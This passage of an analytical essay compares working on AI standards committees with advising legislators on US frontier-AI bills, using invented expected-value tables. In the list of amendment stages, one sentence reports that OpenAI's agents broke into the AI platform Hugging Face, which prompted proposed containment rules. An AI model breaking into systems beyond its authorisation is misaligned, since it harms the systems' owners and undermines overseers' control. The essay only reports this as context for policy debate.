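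Funding limits how much standards work CAISI can do. Its budget is below the $26 million that IFP describes as the useful minimum, and even that amount would pay for only a small team to work with international standards bodies.

CAISSI's aims may also conflict with those of a safety-minded delegate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. An employee CAISSI sent to SC 42 might have to oppose a mandatory test she privately thought was needed.

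### Keeping the job and joining a committee

An expert can keep her job and give the committee 20 days a year, losing only the work she would have done on those days. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes that her job produces 22 units of value over 220 working days, while a year of full-time committee work would produce 5. Her first 20 days on the committee produce 2 of those units, because she would spend them on the clauses she knows best.

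| Choice | Gained on the committee | Lost from the job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves, and nobody replaces her | 5 | 22 | −17 |
| Leaves, and the runner-up does work worth 18 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Stays, and gives the committee 20 days | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Twenty average days at her job are worth 2 units, but she can skip less useful days, so the loss in the table is 1 unit. If the meetings fell in the week before a major model release, the loss could be larger than the gain.

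The first row resembles CAISSI during its hiring stop. The second and third rows give the same result, but in the second, someone has to support her through a year of unpaid work. Staying has the smallest opportunity cost of the three, but it isn't always the best choice. If she stays, nobody fills in for her on the 20 days, whereas a good runner-up would take over most of her work if she left.

Twenty days is half the earlier estimate for following one standard through its enquiry. An employee who tests AI systems every week could need less time if she commented only on the clauses about testing, since she would already know which methods fail. Her manager would still have to let her answer a request at a day's notice.

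Her employer also affects which committee suits her. Since the British vote can't get an AI Act standard approved, someone at the British institute would probably do better to spend her 20 days on SC 42. An employee of an American developer that belongs to INCITS could ask to represent it on the frontier AI standard, INCITS 594, without paying a fee herself.

A company that sends an employee will usually expect her to look after its interests. Before she accepts, she should find out whether she may support a clause that would cost it money. She will also know about product flaws she can't discuss, though she can often propose a test that would catch them without naming the product. She may still make a large difference if the company would otherwise have sent a colleague whose task was to keep the requirements light.

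## Working on legislation instead

A company can release a model regardless of what an AI safety institute finds, and it can ignore a voluntary standard. Legislators can make both harder, so a safety-minded expert might achieve more by advising the people who write laws.

### How laws and standards depend on each other

A law can make a standard matter to companies that would rather ignore it. The EU AI Act does this through presumption of conformity. California's frontier AI law is looser. It requires developers' safety frameworks to show alignment with national and international standards, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. If INCITS finishes its frontier AI standard, a developer in California may have to explain how its framework fits that standard, even though it is voluntary everywhere else.

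A standard can settle what a general legal duty means in practice. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that six members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, outside organisations would judge whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines the risk as acceptable when it has been mitigated enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent assessors could apply that test to the same model and disagree, so whoever writes the assessors' method would decide much of what the duty requires.

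A strict law may achieve little without methods for checking compliance. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't exist yet. A legislator who copied those requirements into a bill would create duties that nobody could check.

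The link between a law and a standard can depend on one phrase. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tells large developers to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches" into their frameworks. If an adviser persuaded the sponsors to name a particular standard there, every large developer would have to address it. If a lobbyist got the phrase deleted, the standard would stay voluntary, however well its delegates had drafted it.

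### What a technical adviser does

An adviser to a member of Congress checks bills for technical mistakes, prepares questions for hearings, meets outside groups and suggests amendments. The member can overrule her. In a ministry or agency, she would write rules and guidance under existing law, or prepare the government's position on new legislation. In an advocacy group, she would send comments to legislators' offices and help decide whether the group supports a bill.

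The July bill shows the kind of mistake she might catch. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The bill's summary says the new regulator could increase that threshold by rule, but doesn't mention lowering it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, for example by training a small model on a larger one's answers, those models could fall outside the law, and the regulator might be unable to lower the threshold to cover them. Changing "increase" to "increase or lower" would fix this.

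The definition of a "very large" developer also leaves a gap, because it requires both gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development. A company that had spent $12 billion but earned only $4 billion would need an annual audit but not continuous outside verification. A lawyer could spot this as easily as an engineer, so a technical adviser is probably easier to replace here than on the computing threshold.

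Advocacy groups already do a lot of this reading. The Institute for Law & AI went through the catastrophic risk provisions of an earlier draft section by section. At least 18 organisations signed a 16 September letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies, which asked senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. Another signature would have added very little, though someone who could explain how to write such a standard might have added more.

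The text of a bill is open to change at several points:

- While it is a discussion draft, the sponsors can change anything. They don't have to answer every comment, as a JTC 21 editor does.
- At markup, a committee meets to amend the bill. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted to use a September markup to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.
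- After a law passes, an agency writes the detailed rules. The July bill would give the regulator 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, rules for licensing outside verifiers, and criteria for when a developer has changed a model or framework enough to trigger new duties.

The last stage most resembles committee work. US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists many more tasks for the new regulator, such as deciding how verifiers submit their assessments. Someone who has drafted similar clauses for a standard would be useful there.

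### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table follows the paper's comparison of the bills.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
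|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Stage | Revision of the July bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |
| Who assesses models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main requirement | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government-set safety standards |

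The SAFE AI Act is now the easiest for an outsider to influence. When its sponsors released an outline on 19 November, Beyer said they were still seeking input on the text from experts and safety leaders (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). An expert could write and send a few pages of comments in three days, while following one standard through its enquiry takes about 40. Many other people will comment too, so she should choose a point that needs her expertise.

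One such point is the draft's most unusual power, which would let the government require companies to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, and to stick to them. Somebody would have to decide how to measure that growth, and companies could easily game a poor measure.

All three proposals face a deadline, because any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so new chairs will decide which bills the committees consider. In October, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that go rogue (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). An adviser who spent the autumn winning over Guthrie's staff will have to start again with the new chair's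 staff.

A law doesn't necessarily take effect sooner than a standard. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost immediately, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the Act passed in February 2027, they would begin in August 2028, the same month as the EU's postponed rules for AI inside regulated products.

### Seven weeks of comments on the FRONTIER Act

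The FRONTIER Act is a useful case because its sponsors rewrote it in public. It began in June 2026 as part of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the draft because it would stop states from making even light rules on AI transparency. Within a week, Trahan told reporters that the text was open to changes (Bloomberg Government, *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says*, 2026).

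The bill followed on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party. It overrode state rules only on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. Public Knowledge then backed it, and Trahan said the sponsors had worked with the group to address its concerns, according to her office's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. By December, Trahan's revised version no longer overrode stronger state laws.

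So comments can change a bill within weeks, but this case shows much less about what any one adviser contributed. The main evidence comes from the sponsor's press releases, which credit organisations and quote people who liked the result. *What They’re Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, has ten supportive quotations. Four credit the sponsors with listening to feedback, and two of those come from the same organisation, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

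The sponsors might also have narrowed the bill without Public Knowledge. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from another bill, so anyone drafting a similar clause a year later had good reason to expect opposition. AVERI's request to clarify the auditing provisions may have been harder to replace, since fewer people know how to audit a frontier developer.

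Improving the text may also have made the bill less likely to pass. Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, is not formally part of the revised one, though the two are still talking. He may have left because of state laws or for some other reason. An adviser who strengthens a clause should count any votes lost as a result, just as a delegate should count the delay she causes.

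A fellowship programme could test the influence of individuals more directly. If 40 congressional offices wanted a technical fellow and the programme had only 20, it could assign the fellows by lottery, then compare how many AI amendments the offices with and without fellows proposed and how many reached a final text. This would still only measure changes to bills, most of which never become law.

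### The White House accord

Drafting is moving fastest outside Congress and the standards committees. Reuters reported on 3 December that six AI companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These steps carry out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

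Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the White House task force that set the auditing deadline, but we don't know who is writing the minimum standards. It could be his officials, CAISSI staff, the auditors or the companies. An expert who wanted to help would have to find out quickly, because on 5 December the deadline was eight weeks away, compared with the 41 months that EN 18286 took.

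Such a short deadline favours people the drafters already know. Someone working on INCITS 594 with experts from the companies and NIST may be able to call a drafter directly, while a newcomer probably can't. What the drafters write will be voluntary, but it could still outlast the accord. If Congress later requires developers to follow accepted industry practice, as the July FRONTIER Act would have done, companies could cite whatever the drafters wrote in January as that practice.

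### The European reform of standardisation law

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed reforming the EU's standardisation law, which governs how the Commission requests and cites harmonised standards. The European Parliament and national governments still have to agree on a text, so the current rules will probably cover most of the first AI Act standards. The reform is more likely to affect their second versions.

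A committee seat would lose value if the final law made it much easier for the Commission to write its own technical rules when a standard is late or weak. An expert on testing might then do better to advise the Commission. But the threat of Commission rules could also help her inside the committee, because companies that dislike a strict clause might still prefer it to rules they can't vote on.

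Other changes would make a seat more valuable. If consumer groups and trade unions gained a vote, for example, their delegates could do more than comment. If the committees had to publish their comment tables, those delegates could show that a company had blocked a safety clause. An adviser to a member of the European Parliament could propose either change, and it would affect European standards on every subject, not only AI. Few such advisers have attended a comment resolution meeting, so a former delegate would bring unusual experience to the job.

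### A small chance of a large effect

Legislation can do things that no standard can, such as authorise funding. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISSI, compared with the $15 million the centre had, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The $100 million is more than IFP says the centre needs. But the draft never became law, and an authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, which it must do in a separate law.

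Standards usually offer a smaller effect with better odds, because the committee will probably publish something. Suppose an expert can spend a year on either kind of work. All the numbers here are invented:

- As a legislative adviser, she makes a bill five percentage points more likely to include a clause on outside testing. The clause is worth 400 units if the bill becomes law, which has a 10% chance. Her expected value is 0.10 × 0.05 × 400, or 2 units.
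- As a delegate, she makes a standard ten percentage points more likely to include a similar clause. The committee has an 80% chance of publishing the standard, and the clause is worth 25 units if it does. Her expected value is 0.80 × 0.10 × 25, also 2 units.

The delegate has an 8% chance of changing a published standard, while the adviser has a 0.5% chance of changing a law.

The chance of a law passing seems the factor most likely to change which option is better, because it is so uncertain. It also affects the value of working on the standard if the law would make companies follow that standard. Suppose the delegate's clause is worth 10 units while the standard is voluntary and 160 once a law backs it. With a 10% chance of a law, the clause's expected value is the 25 units above. The next table changes only the chance of a law.

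| Chance of a law | Legislative adviser | Delegate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.2 |

The adviser's work is worth more than the delegate's only when the chance is above 10%. A law would make the delegate's clause more valuable too, so the gap is smaller than it would be if the two kinds of work were independent.

Recent experience doesn't settle which row is right. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. If each had independently had a 20% chance of reaching it by then, there would have been about a 9% chance that none did. That suggests the odds are low, and a bill that reaches the floor is still a long way from becoming law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who admired the July bill, called passing such legislation "a pretty heavy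 lift". But the count predates the election and the two strongest bills. The right figure should also include any later bill that copies the adviser's clause, since sponsors often reuse text from lapsed bills.

She should also check her estimate of her own influence on the text. Five percentage points might be reasonable for a technical flaw that few others would notice. On whether federal law should override state law, her influence could easily be a hundredth of that, because dozens of organisations are already pressing the sponsors. The delegate's work would then be worth far more than the legislative work in every row of the table.

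A funder that supports 100 advisers, each working on a different clause of the same bill, still faces a 90% chance that the bill will fail and none of them will change the law. With 100 delegates spread across many different standards, it can expect about eight to get their clauses published. The expected value is the same in both cases, but the funder would learn much sooner whether the delegates were any good.

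The expert can work on standards first and switch later. If she works on INCITS 594 now and Congress passes a law in 2027, she can move to the agency that writes the detailed rules, or comment on them from outside. She would already have draft wording for a testing clause and know which objections companies will raise. If no law passes, she will still have worked on a standard that companies might use.
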